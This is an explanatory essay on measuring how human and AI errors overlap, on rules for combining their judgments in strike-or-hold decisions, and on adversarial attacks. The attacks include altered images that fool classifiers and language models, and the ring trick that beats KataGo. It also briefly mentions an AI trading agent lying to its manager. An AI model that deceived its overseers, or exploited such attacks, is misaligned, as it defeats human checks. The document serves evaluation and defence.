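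*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar, earlier study with more than 420 people and one small model, GPT-5-mini, using questions about science, facts, long documents and deception. The table uses Sonnet's results for the later study, and some of its figures are calculated from the published ones.

| | Shi and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
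|---|---|---|
| **Human accuracy** | 62.5% | 49.9% |
| **AI accuracy** | 65.3% | 68.9% |
| **Only the human right** | 12.7% | 8.9% |
| **Only the AI right** | 15.5% | about 28% |
| **Both wrong** | 22% | about 22% |
| **Both wrong if independent** | 13% | about 16% |

In both studies, people and AI were wrong together more often than chance would predict, but far less often than if they had simply shared their errors. The third row is the region where a human could be useful, because it contains the AI errors that people would have corrected. In the study by Shi and colleagues, someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0 percent of the time, almost 13 points better than Sonnet alone. (Finding a rule that comes anywhere near this is a separate problem, which neither study solved.)

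The useful region was smaller in the study by Xu and colleagues, where the AI led by 19 points, because the people were wrong too often, including on the questions that the AI missed. The study's figures imply a phi of roughly 0.3, somewhat lower than in the later study, so more similar errors do not explain the smaller region. An evaluator who chose a partner only for low error correlation could end up with someone who guesses, since a guesser's errors are not correlated with anything.

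Shi and colleagues found that people's errors correlated less with either model's errors (phi of about 0.41) than the two models' errors did with each other (0.60). On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate than people overall. This supports Scharre's view that a person adds a kind of protection that a second machine may not. The support is weaker than it looks because the researchers compared a committee of three people with each model, and an operator at a console is usually alone.

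Several people together can be much more likely than one person to get a case right when a model gets it wrong. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 diagnoses by physicians on an online training platform. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses. The list left out the right diagnosis in 34 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the model. In the cases a model missed, a single physician named the right diagnosis 30 to 38 percent of the time, and a group of five physicians did so 55 to 65 percent of the time.

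Those physicians also did worse than usual on the cases that the models missed. Across all cases, a single physician named the right diagnosis 51 percent of the time and a group of five did so 78 percent of the time. But when a physician and a model were both wrong, they were less likely than two wrong models to have put the same wrong diagnosis first. This matters when a human checks a machine's decisions, because if an operator and a machine make different mistakes about the same contact, their disagreement at least shows the operator that something is wrong, which a shared mistake would not.

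None of these figures can be applied to current AI without a new test. The models in the medical study are now several generations old, and the other two studies used models well below today's best. Shi and colleagues also deliberately left out tasks that a model had nearly mastered, such as spotting hidden backdoors in code, where one model scored 95.8 percent. The useful region cannot exceed the AI's error rate, so it would have been at most 4.2 percent on that task. However, the two studies with online volunteers did not include experts, who might correct more of the AI's errors.

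In some settings, there may be no cases that people get right and the machine gets wrong. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with groups of mid-career and senior physicians on 40 cases, and counted a group as right if more than half of its members were. The model was right on 36 cases, and both groups of physicians were wrong on the other four. By the rule of three, cases in which a group is right and the model is wrong could still make up as much as 7.5 percent of the total, but this small study gives no evidence that the physicians' judgment would have added anything to the model's. It supports Heller's argument that putting a person in charge can simply add errors.

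### How seeing the machine's answer changes the overlap

All the figures above come from people who judged without help. A person who approves a machine's proposals sees them before deciding, which can remove the independence that the audit measured.

Shi and colleagues had other people judge the same questions with AI help. In one version, Sonnet offered its three most likely answers, each with a reason, in random order. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in most of the answers. The researchers then looked separately at the questions each model had got wrong when working alone.

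| Human accuracy | No help | Help from Sonnet | Help from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All questions** | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| **Questions Sonnet got wrong** | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| **Questions Gemini got wrong** | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Average accuracy hardly changed, because people with help did better on the questions that the model got right. But with Sonnet's help, people made over 40 percent fewer useful corrections, and the share of all questions that both the person and the model got wrong rose from 22 to about 28 percent.

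The researchers didn't assign people to the conditions at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A weaker group of people, however, would have done worse on all kinds of questions. These people did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, with two different models and two kinds of help, which is what one would expect if they were following the model. (Why people defer, and what can be done about it, is a matter for tests of the human check itself.)

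An audit therefore needs a second round in which people work with the machine as they would in practice. The first round measures the most that people could add, and the second measures how much of that they still add when working with the machine. Both rounds must use the same number of people per case. In an early version of Shi and colleagues' data, one dataset had about seven answers per question from people without help and about three from people with help. The larger panel was more accurate just because it was larger, which made the help look less useful than it was.

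### Overlap on severe errors

These studies count errors but mostly do not measure how severe they are. Zöller and colleagues say they did not consider how each diagnosis would affect patients. Amoei and colleagues recommend a separate, stricter limit for cases that could cause serious harm, but they know of no hospital that has published even the basic four-way table for its own cases.

The average overlap between human and machine errors can be a poor guide to their overlap on severe errors. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors, five of them severe, and a person would have been right on 80 of the 100 cases. The average overlap would be the same whether the person was right on all five severe cases or on none of them.

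The closest thing to evidence comes from the robot questions in the study by Shi and colleagues, where accepting a dangerous task is clearly worse than refusing a harmless one. Among tasks that named specific objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet was better at avoiding needless refusals. It accepted 15 safe tasks that people refused, while people accepted one that Sonnet refused. So people were most useful for avoiding the worse error, accepting an unsafe task. But their accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7 percent to 81.2 percent with help from Sonnet and to 84.9 percent with help from Gemini.

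The advantage can also go the other way. In questions about whether an AI trading agent had lied to its manager, people correctly judged 31 reports honest that Sonnet had wrongly called deceptive, while Sonnet caught four deceptive reports that people missed. People caught no deceptive reports that Sonnet missed. If a missed lie is the severe error, people corrected only Sonnet's less severe errors.

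An ordinary audit, like an ordinary accuracy test, will contain too few severe errors to show whether people and machines make the same ones. But the rate of shared severe errors is the machine's severe error rate multiplied by the share of those errors that people also make, so evaluators can estimate these two quantities separately. They can run the machine alone on a very large number of cases, save the cases where it makes severe errors, mix them with ordinary cases and give them all to people who haven't seen the machine's answers.

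The machine in the earlier worked example makes a severe error in 0.05 percent of its decisions, or about 60 in 120,000 cases. If people judged all 60 of those cases correctly, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 5 percent on the share they get wrong, and so a bound of about one in 40,000 on the rate of shared severe errors. People would need to judge only those 60 cases and perhaps a few hundred ordinary ones, instead of all 120,000. The bound holds only if the 60 errors have different causes. If one software fault caused them all, the result would show little more than that people can spot that fault.

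## Combining human and machine judgments

A paired audit shows how many of the machine's errors a person could correct. The benefit of combining their judgments depends on the rule used to reach a single decision. With a good rule, even the less accurate judge's input can improve the result, but a bad rule makes the pair do worse than the better judge alone.

### Weighting two estimates

Suppose that a machine and a human each estimate how far from a base an incoming missile will land. The machine's errors have a standard deviation, or spread, of *a* = 1 km, and the human's have a spread of *b* = 2 km. Both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. The combined estimate gives the human a weight of *w* and the machine the remaining 1 − *w*. If their errors have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the combined error is

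*V* = *w*²*b*² + (1 − *w*)²*a*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rab*

With no weight on the human, *V* is just *a*². The slope of *V* at that point is 2*a*(*rb* − *a*), so a little weight on the human lowers the variance only if *rb* is less than *a*, or

*r* < *a*/*b*

The noisier human therefore deserves positive weight only if the error correlation is below the ratio of the machine's spread to the human's, which is 0.5 here. The best weight is where the slope of *V* reaches zero:

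*w* = (*a*² − *rab*) / (*a*² + *b*² − 2*rab*)

At a correlation of 0.2, this is 0.6/4.2, or about 0.14. The variance then falls from 1 to about 0.91. A simple average of the two estimates would raise it to 1.45.

| Error correlation | Best weight on the human | Variance at best weight | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| **0.2** | 0.14 | 0.91 | 1.45 |
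| **0.5** | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| **0.8** | −0.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 |

In the last row, the human's estimate gets a negative weight, which puts the best estimate outside the range of the two. If the machine's estimate is 100 km and the human's is 106, the best estimate is 98. At such a high correlation, both are probably wrong in the same direction and the human by more, so moving the machine's estimate away from the human's probably brings it closer to the truth. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, warn that small mistakes in estimating the spreads or the correlation can change negative weights drastically. Forecasters usually set these weights to zero.

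The method goes back to a 1969 paper on forecasting by Bates and Granger, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). Calculated weights often do worse than a simple average on new data, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) offers a correction, and Elliott, an economist, notes that Bates and Granger had already seen the problem. The puzzle is a good reason to use a simple average when the judges are of similar quality, since equal weights are exactly right when the spreads are equal. But at a correlation of 0.2, a simple average beats the machine alone only if the human's spread is less than about 1.5 times the machine's, so the puzzle doesn't justify averaging a machine with a human who is twice as noisy.

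The weight on the human judgment doesn't have to be exact. Any positive weight below twice the best one improves on the machine alone, which in the example means any weight below 0.29. A weight of 0.1 gets most of the benefit, while weighting the two judgments equally makes the estimate worse than the machine's alone.

### Why disagreement helps

Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, found a simple way to express what a combination gains. They call it the ambiguity of the group, and it measures how far the members' answers lie from the group's combined answer. For squared errors,

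error of the combination = average error of the members − disagreement among them

Suppose the missile will land 10 km away. The machine predicts 12 km and the human predicts 7 km, so their squared errors are 4 and 9, which average 6.5. The mean of the two predictions is 9.5 km, and each prediction is 2.5 km from it, so the disagreement is 6.25. The squared error of the mean is the difference between 6.5 and 6.25, or 0.25. If the human had predicted 13 km instead, the individual errors would have been the same size, but the disagreement would have been 0.25 and the squared error of the mean 6.25.

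In that second case, the mean is worse than the machine's own answer. The formula guarantees only that a combination is at least as good as its average member, not that it beats the best one. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that a member's best weight can be zero, either because it is too poor or because it is so similar to the rest that it adds nothing.

Disagreement is easier to measure than error because evaluators do not need to know the right answer. An army could record how far its operators and its machine differ on live contacts that are never identified. A large disagreement proves that at least one of them is badly wrong, but both can be badly wrong even when they differ little.

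### What can be guaranteed when the correlation is unknown

Evaluators can only estimate the correlation. If they measure 0.2 from 100 cases, the true value could plausibly be between about 0 and 0.38. If it is 0.38, giving the human's judgment a weight of 0.14 would produce almost exactly the same variance as using the machine alone.

A cautious evaluator can choose the weight that suits the highest plausible correlation. If that is 0.4, the human gets a weight of about 0.06, and the variance is at most 0.99. If the correlation could be 0.5 or more, no positive weight is certain to help. Entering a correlation of 1 into the formula as a precaution would be a mistake, because it gives the human a weight of −1 and a predicted variance of zero. Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, warns physicists against this mistake when combining results from different experiments.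 The most pessimistic correlation is the ratio of the spreads, here 0.5.

Robotics engineers face the same problem when they merge position estimates from sensors that may share errors. Their standard method, covariance intersection, avoids overstating the precision of the merged estimate, however correlated the errors are. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) explains that when two estimates each have a variance of 1, this method leaves the variance at 1, whereas assuming independence would halve it. The drawback is that the method cannot use independent information even when there is some, which *State Estimation* (2026) describes as pessimism.

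*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines what is needed to guarantee that an AI helps a person who doesn't know how good it is. The person knows their own accuracy and can see how the AI's answers relate to their own, but has little data on how the AI's answers relate to the truth. Byun and Wilder looked for a rule that uses the AI's answer and does at least as well as the person alone for every plausible level of AI quality, and better for at least one.

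If the errors of the two are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, such a rule exists as long as the AI's answers have at least some minimum positive link to the truth. If the errors may be positively correlated, it exists only when

*γ* < *δ* × (1 − *R*²)

Here *γ* is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors, *δ* is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's answers and the truth, and *R*² is the share of the variation in the truth that the person's judgment explains. This is an equivalent form of their condition, for normally distributed errors. If the person's judgment explains 75 percent of the variation, *δ* must be more than four times *γ*.

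The algebra also works with the roles reversed, when the machine is well tested and the human's quality is uncertain. If the machine explains 95 percent of the variation, *δ* must be more than 20 times *γ*. The better the machine, the less shared error a human can have and still be certain to help. If the human's quality were known, their judgment would help whenever it contained anything new. The combination is guaranteed to improve only on the judge whose quality is known, and that judge may not be the better of the two.

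Byun and Wilder tested their rule on people's forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments, using GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini as the AI. The AI's errors had a modest positive correlation with people's, and adding its forecasts lowered the squared error by about 3 percent. Instructing the AI to reason as a contrarian made its own forecasts less accurate, but its errors became negatively correlated with people's and the reduction in squared error grew to about 6 percent. This was the only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task that turned a positive correlation negative, so prompting is not a reliable way to produce negatively correlated errors.

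### Rules for yes-or-no decisions

Nobody can fire 14 percent of an interceptor. When the decision is to strike or to hold, a rule has to state what happens when the two judges disagree. Suppose that a machine and a human judge the same 10,000 harmless aircraft and 100 missiles, with these invented results:

| Who would strike | Harmless aircraft | Missiles |
|---|---|---|
| **Both** | 4 | 87 |
| **Only the machine** | 6 | 8 |
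| **Only the human** | 16 | 3 |
| **Neither** | 9,974 | 2 |

The same judgments produce very different outcomes under different rules:

| Rule | Wrongful strikes | Missed missiles |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine alone** | 10 | 5 |
| **Human alone** | 20 | 10 |
| **Strike only if both agree** | 4 | 13 |
| **Strike if either says so** | 26 | 2 |
| **Follow the machine unless the human is sure it is wrong** | 6 | 6 |

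The last row assumes the human is sure about four of the machine's six unshared wrongful strikes and mistakenly sure about one of its eight unshared hits.

Requiring agreement cuts wrongful strikes from 10 to 4 but raises missed missiles from 5 to 13. Average accuracy falls slightly, since there are 17 mistakes instead of 15. Whether this is worth it depends on how many missed missiles are as bad as one wrongful strike. Requiring agreement has the lowest expected loss if that number is above 3.5, as it would be if the harmless aircraft were full airliners and each missile threatened a few soldiers. Between 0.25 and 3.5, it is best to follow the machine unless the human is sure. Following the machine alone is best between about 0.19 and 0.25, and striking on either judgment is best below that.

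Under the agreement rule, shared errors also have opposite effects on the two kinds of mistake. The four wrongful strikes that remain are the ones where the human and the machine make the same error. But the rule misses every missile that either of them misses, so it misses fewer if they overlook the same ones. The rule therefore works best with a human whose false alarms differ from the machine's but who overlooks the same missiles. A single error correlation across all cases would hide this difference.

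In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985, final version 1986), Sah and Stiglitz analysed the same choice for organisations that screen projects. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two screeners in a row accept it. In a polyarchy, if one screener rejects a project, the other can still accept it. If each screener independently accepts a project with probability *p*, it passes a hierarchy with probability *p*² and a polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*). For example, if each screener accepts 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones, a hierarchy accepts 64 percent of the good and 9 percent of the bad, while a polyarchy accepts 96 percent of the good and 51 percent of the bad.

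The two systems differ only on projects that get one acceptance and one rejection. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that the polyarchy is better if those projects are worth accepting on average, and the hierarchy is better if they are not. For the battery, the disagreements are over 22 harmless aircraft and 11 missiles, so striking all 33 makes sense only if striking a harmless aircraft is less than half as bad as missing a missile.

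They also show that the rule changes how strict each screener should be. A screener who knows that a second person will check every acceptance can accept more, and in their model the best standard is laxer in a hierarchy than in a polyarchy. Operators and engineers may adjust in the same way, so error rates measured separately may not hold once the two work in sequence.

A fair test of the agreement rule should also compare it with a stricter machine acting alone. Engineers can reduce wrongful strikes by raising the threat score at which the machine fires, without adding a human to the decision. If a machine with a higher threshold made only 4 wrongful strikes and missed only 9 missiles, the agreement rule would miss 4 more missiles without preventing any more wrongful strikes.

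### What silence means

If the human always gives a verdict in time, a veto ("strike unless the human objects") and a required approval ("strike only if the human approves") lead to the same strikes. Sah and Stiglitz prove this equivalence for organisations and note that the two arrangements need different communication.

That difference matters when a link fails or time runs out. Suppose the human manages to answer in only half of cases, whatever the contact is. Under required approval, the battery makes about 2 wrongful strikes but misses 56 or 57 of the 100 missiles. Under a veto, it makes 7 wrongful strikes and misses 9 missiles. The choice between having a human "in the loop" and "on the loop" is therefore largely a choice about what the machine should do when it hears nothing. (Whether a person who does answer really objects to the machine's errors is a further matter, which only tests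 can settle.)

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is the strictest form of the agreement rule. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, so that crew cannot launch if either officer refuses or fails to act. This protects against one officer who is mad, mistaken or disloyal, but makes a properly ordered launch somewhat more likely to fail. It gives much less protection against a false order that looks genuine, because both officers would receive it.

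### When to let one judge overrule the other

The rule that lets a human overrule the machine only when the human is sure did well in the example, and some theory supports it. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) considered judges who give calibrated probabilities, meaning that events they give a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. They proved that if a rule is never less accurate than the least accurate judge, whatever the situation, it must always follow the same judge, except when another is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident judge can all be less accurate than every judge involved.

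A calibrated human who is 95 percent confident can still be wrong every time the machine disagrees. If the human calls 1,000 contacts hostile with that confidence, and 50 are harmless, the machine might disagree about exactly those 50. The human would then be wrong in every dispute. Calibration over all cases therefore doesn't show how often a judge is right when the other judge disagrees.

The theorem rules out a guarantee for people who know nothing about how the two judges' errors relate. Evaluators may still find a good rule by testing, and Peng and colleagues recommend learning from cases where both judgments and the right answer are known. A paired audit supplies such cases. In the example, it would show that missiles make up 8 of the 14 contacts only the machine would strike and 3 of the 19 only the human would strike.

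People who combine the judgments in their heads also have difficulty knowing how much weight to give agreement. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and raise a false alarm for 1 percent of healthy patients. After one alarm, the chance of disease is only 6.5 percent. After two independent alarms, it is 83.1 percent. But if the doctor also raises an alarm for a tenth of the healthy patients the AI wrongly flags, the chance after two alarms is only about 33 percent.

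Someone who treats shared evidence as independent will therefore be far too confident. Amin and colleagues model a person who always makes this mistake. The AI's advice still helps if the person already knows less than half of the AI's information. If the person knows more than half, advice from a weak AI does harm, because the person counts the same evidence twice. In one version of the model, where two-thirds of the AI's information overlaps with the person's, the person with advice beats both the AI alone and the person alone only if the AI's information is between about 0.7 and 1.1 times as precise as the person's. Above that range, the AI does better by itself. This supports Heller's view that supervision can make a good machine's decisions worse, though in the model a person who allowed correctly for the overlap would always benefit from the advice.

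### Whether a second machine could do the same job

If the human is valuable because they make different mistakes from the first machine, a second machine might provide the same benefit more cheaply. It would answer in milliseconds and could work through 60,000 test cases without tiring.

For numerical estimates, this is a strong argument. Suppose the second machine is as accurate as the first, with a spread of 1 km. The variance of their average is (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. Adding the human in the example reduced the variance to 0.91, so adding the second machine is better if *r* is below about 0.83. At a correlation of 0.6, for instance, the variance falls to 0.80. The human's errors had a correlation of only 0.2 with the first machine's, but their spread was twice as large.

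Adding the human to the pair of machines may still help. If the human's errors have a correlation of 0.2 with each machine's, the best weight on the human is now 0.10, and the variance falls to 0.76. This reduction is about half of what the human contributed beside one machine, so a human who was barely worth the cost and delay then would no longer be worth it once there are two machines.

For yes-or-no decisions, the second machine must match the human on the cases that the first machine proposes to strike. In the example, the human would stop 6 of the first machine's 10 wrongful strikes and block 8 of its 95 hits. A second machine that stops at least 6 of the wrongful strikes and blocks no more than 8 of the hits is at least as good as the human on those cases, whatever its average accuracy. If the 10 wrongful strikes include one on an airliner and nine on drones, the second machine must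 also be at least as likely as the human to stop the strike on the airliner.

Evaluators can check this by running the second machine on the first machine's saved errors. Buying the second machine from another company does not prove that it is independent, because models from different companies often fail together. In the study by Shi and colleagues, two such models shared more errors with each other than either did with people. The advantage must also hold when conditions change. If both machines use the same radar feed, map or training data, one fault there can make both fail. A human who sees only the same radar screen is also vulnerable to a radar fault, and a second machine with its own infrared camera may be more independent than that human.

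Armies can also lose the differences in judgment that make combining judgments useful. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 576 medical novices who were learning to diagnose lung cancer from scans. Those who had AI help during training became more accurate, but they shared more errors with one another than those who had it only while doing the task, which reduces the benefit of pooling their judgments. The abstract reports errors shared among people, not errors shared with the AI. Still, an army that trains all its operators on the machine's answers should check whether they can spot its mistakes.

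Three or more judges can use a rule between requiring unanimity and letting any one of them act. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out how many members a committee should have and how many must agree, given the cost of each evaluation. For instance, two machines and a human could strike whenever any two of them vote to. But two machines with the same fault could then outvote the human, so an army that keeps the human to stop shared machine errors would have to give that person a veto.

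## Testing both under deliberate deception

The rules for combining a human and a machine rely on error rates measured when nobody was trying to cause errors. In war, an enemy looks for ways to cause them, so they no longer occur at random. As with the sentry gun and the blanket, a trick that was rare in testing can become common once the enemy discovers it, and it can reverse a comparison between human and machine without becoming very common.

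For example, suppose a machine errs on 0.01 percent of ordinary contacts but on 90 percent of contacts that use a certain trick. A human errs on 1 percent of ordinary contacts and 10 percent of those that use the trick. If the enemy uses the trick on a share *q* of all contacts, their error rates are:

- Machine: 0.0001(1 − *q*) + 0.9*q*
- Human: 0.01(1 − *q*) + 0.1*q*

On ordinary contacts, the machine errs one hundredth as often as the human. But their overall error rates are equal when *q* is about 0.012, so the machine errs more often if the enemy uses the trick on more than about one contact in 80.

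A longer test with ordinary cases would not reveal how easily the machine or the human can be deceived. Evaluators have to assign people to try to deceive both, and record how much time, computing power and access to the system the attempt took. A system that withstands two engineers for a week may still be deceived by a government that spends a year on it. A successful trick is more dangerous against the machine, because it will usually work on every copy.

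### Why machines misread altered images

The best-studied adversarial inputs are slightly altered photographs. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that correctly recognises an elephant but confidently labels it a clock after a faint pattern is added. Most people would take the pattern for a flaw in the image, if they noticed it at all.

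Arithmetic helps explain why such small changes can have such a large effect. A common type of classifier takes a picture as 150,528 numbers (224 by 224 pixels in three colours). Suppose its score for "aircraft" is a weighted sum of these numbers, with positive and negative weights of equal size. If every number shifts slightly in a random direction, most of the effects cancel out, and the total typically grows with the square root of 150,528, or about 388. If each number shifts in the harmful direction, the effects add up and the total grows with 150,528 itself, so the designed change has about 388 times the effect of random noise of the same strength. Real networks are more complicated, but many behave much like a weighted sum when the changes are tiny. A classifier can therefore work well despite dust and rain and still fail on a deliberately designed pattern.

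Veerabadran and colleagues describe two other explanations. The first is that networks learn features that people hardly use, which correlate with an object in the training pictures but don't define it. The second is a theoretical argument that any classifier, human or machine, that sometimes errs on noisy or naturally varied images must also be vulnerable to inputs like these. If that is right, people can be fooled too, though not necessarily by the same inputs as machines.

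Such tricks also work on physical objects. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier experiments in which altered images still misled classifiers when photographed under real lighting, and a patch that made classifiers report a toaster from several viewpoints. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) used pictures of three-dimensional objects that a workshop could have built and that a machine misread from several angles. It also used photographs in which a small patch near the edge, covering about 2 percent of the pixels, made the machine classify a daisy as a jaguar. These demonstrations show that such tricks are possible, but not how often one would work at two kilometres, in haze, on a moving vehicle.

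Newer systems that describe pictures in words have the same weakness. Zhaoyi Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had misled commercial models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, in more than 90 percent of attempts by making subtle changes to images, without access to the models' internal workings.

### How much hardening helps

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which engineers add deceptive images to the training data along with the right answers. It helps, but attacks still cause many errors. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied four strong classifiers trained this way. The best was right on 79.7 percent of ordinary pictures and on 62.3 percent when a standard set of attacks could shift each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255, so its error rate nearly doubled. The weakest classifier's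 accuracy fell from 71.0 to 42.2 percent.

These figures also apply only to the attacks tested, and an attacker needs only one way past a defence. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of such defences, describes a cycle in which researchers build a defence against one kind of attack and others then find an attack it does not cover.

For each pair of hardened classifiers, Reznik and colleagues used a program to search for images that one would confidently label as, say, a lion and the other as a race car. This produced 1,008 images. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each image. Each classifier matched the people's answers about half the time (48.6 to 51.3 percent), whereas the majority answer of the other participants matched a person's answer 85 to 87 percent of the time.

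The first figure had to average 50 percent because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so anyone who agreed with one disagreed with the other. The experiment does show that none of the four matched people much more closely than the rest. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other hardened classifiers that were not used to make the images. They matched a person's answer 67.3 percent of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3 percent of the time.

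Hardening makes a classifier fail less often, but many of its remaining failures are on images that people label differently than it does. This is encouraging for someone designing a human check, because a person who saw the image could object.

### How amateurs came to beat superhuman Go programs

The clearest case of a highly accurate machine failing against an opponent comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, plays far better than any human. Its strength depends partly on how many search steps it takes before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query the copy for its response to any position, but had no access to its internal workings.

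The attacking program first learned to make KataGo pass too early and lose on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo with its search switched off, after training that used 0.13 percent as much computing as KataGo's. The researchers then wrote a rule that blocked the trick, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. When they repeated the same training against the patched version, it revealed a much more serious weakness.

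In the new attack, the attacking program gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the whole ring. At 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 97 percent of games. At 10 million steps, which would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, it still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo.

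The attacking program is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to *Human games*, a collection of the researchers' game records. The program chose its moves as if its opponent would play like KataGo, which may have weakened it a little. Yet it beat KataGo, which beats every professional, so no single scale of playing strength can describe the novice, the attacking program and KataGo.

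People can also use the trick themselves. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* describes him as one level below the top amateur ranking. Without computer help during play, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on a popular Go server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a top professional almost certain to beat anyone.

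These losses are weak evidence about KataGo's ordinary play. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes*, from CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, explains that such rings rarely occur in human games but that an opponent can reliably create them. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo heavily since 2019, but they were not looking for the weakness, and their use did not protect KataGo against a deliberate attack. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness in those three years.

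### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker could no longer win at modest search settings. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns improving for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case the old design had caused the weakness.

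| Defence | Search steps per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Training on ring positions, to May 2023** | 4,096 | 47% |
| **Training on ring positions, to May 2024** | 65,536 | 56% |
| **Nine rounds of attack and defence** | 65,536 | 42% |
| **A different kind of network** | 65,536 | 78% |

All four of these attacks used some form of ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. The trick won 91 percent of games at 512 search steps but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

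The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the defended program lost only a few percent of games to attackers it had already met. When the researchers trained a new attacker with less than 5 percent as much computing, it won 81 percent of games at 512 search steps but only 4 percent at 4,096. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computing, and in the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

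In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the same research, KataGo's developer gives a plausible reason for the difficulty. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and such rings are so rare in those games that it had too few examples. Rings also vary enormously. An attacker tends to find one or two variations that work and stop looking, so fixing those weaknesses leaves many others.

It is unclear whether the weakness still exists. The KataGo (2026) release notes, through May of that year, list no fix since the study by Tseng and colleagues. But the project trains its networks separately from the software, so a newer network could have improved without the notes recording it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

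Passing a test of known tricks shows only that a defender can handle those tricks, so evaluators should train or hire new attackers after every repair. Tseng and colleagues also suggest measuring whether an attacker can cause blunders that a human would avoid, how much computing it takes to find an attack, and whether giving the defender more time to think removes the problem.

A modest human player could usefully supervise KataGo only with a narrow instruction, such as to step in when a large ring forms. Even beginners can learn to see that danger, but somebody has to discover the trick before writing the instruction. A supervisor who overruled KataGo whenever a position looked wrong would lose many games that KataGo would have won.

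### How far subtle changes affect people

People are also sensitive to changes designed to fool machines, though usually much less so. Elsayed and colleagues designed changes to fool ten image networks at once, and made the networks blur each picture roughly as the human eye does. They showed the altered pictures to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds, followed by scrambled patterns, and asked them to choose between two answers such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, they flipped each change upside down before adding it to the picture, which added just as much noise but hardly affected machines.

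People made more mistakes with the designed patterns. Veerabadran and colleagues report an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points in what appear to be the same data. By contrast, the patterns fooled two networks 57 to 89 percent of the time, though neither network had been used to design them.

Elsayed and colleagues report that the altered pictures did not generally fool people who had unlimited time to look. In a later experiment, also without a time limit, there was a small effect: people made errors on 13.5 percent of the altered cat and dog pictures and 8.9 percent of the controls. The patterns may have caused some of this difference by covering useful parts of the image.

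Veerabadran and colleagues then used much fainter patterns and no time limit. In one experiment, people saw two versions of the same photograph, for instance of an omelette, and had to say which looked more like a cat. One version had a pattern that pushed machines towards "cat", and the other had a pattern that pushed them towards something else. With the faintest patterns, which shifted colours by at most 2 steps out of 255, people chose the intended version 52 percent of the time. A network that had not been used to design the patterns chose it 85.3 percent of the time. Chance is 50 percent, so the patterns moved people by 2 points and the network by about 35. Even the 2 points overstate the danger to an operator, because people were forced to choose between two pictures, neither of which showed a cat. When asked what a single altered picture showed, people made few mistakes.

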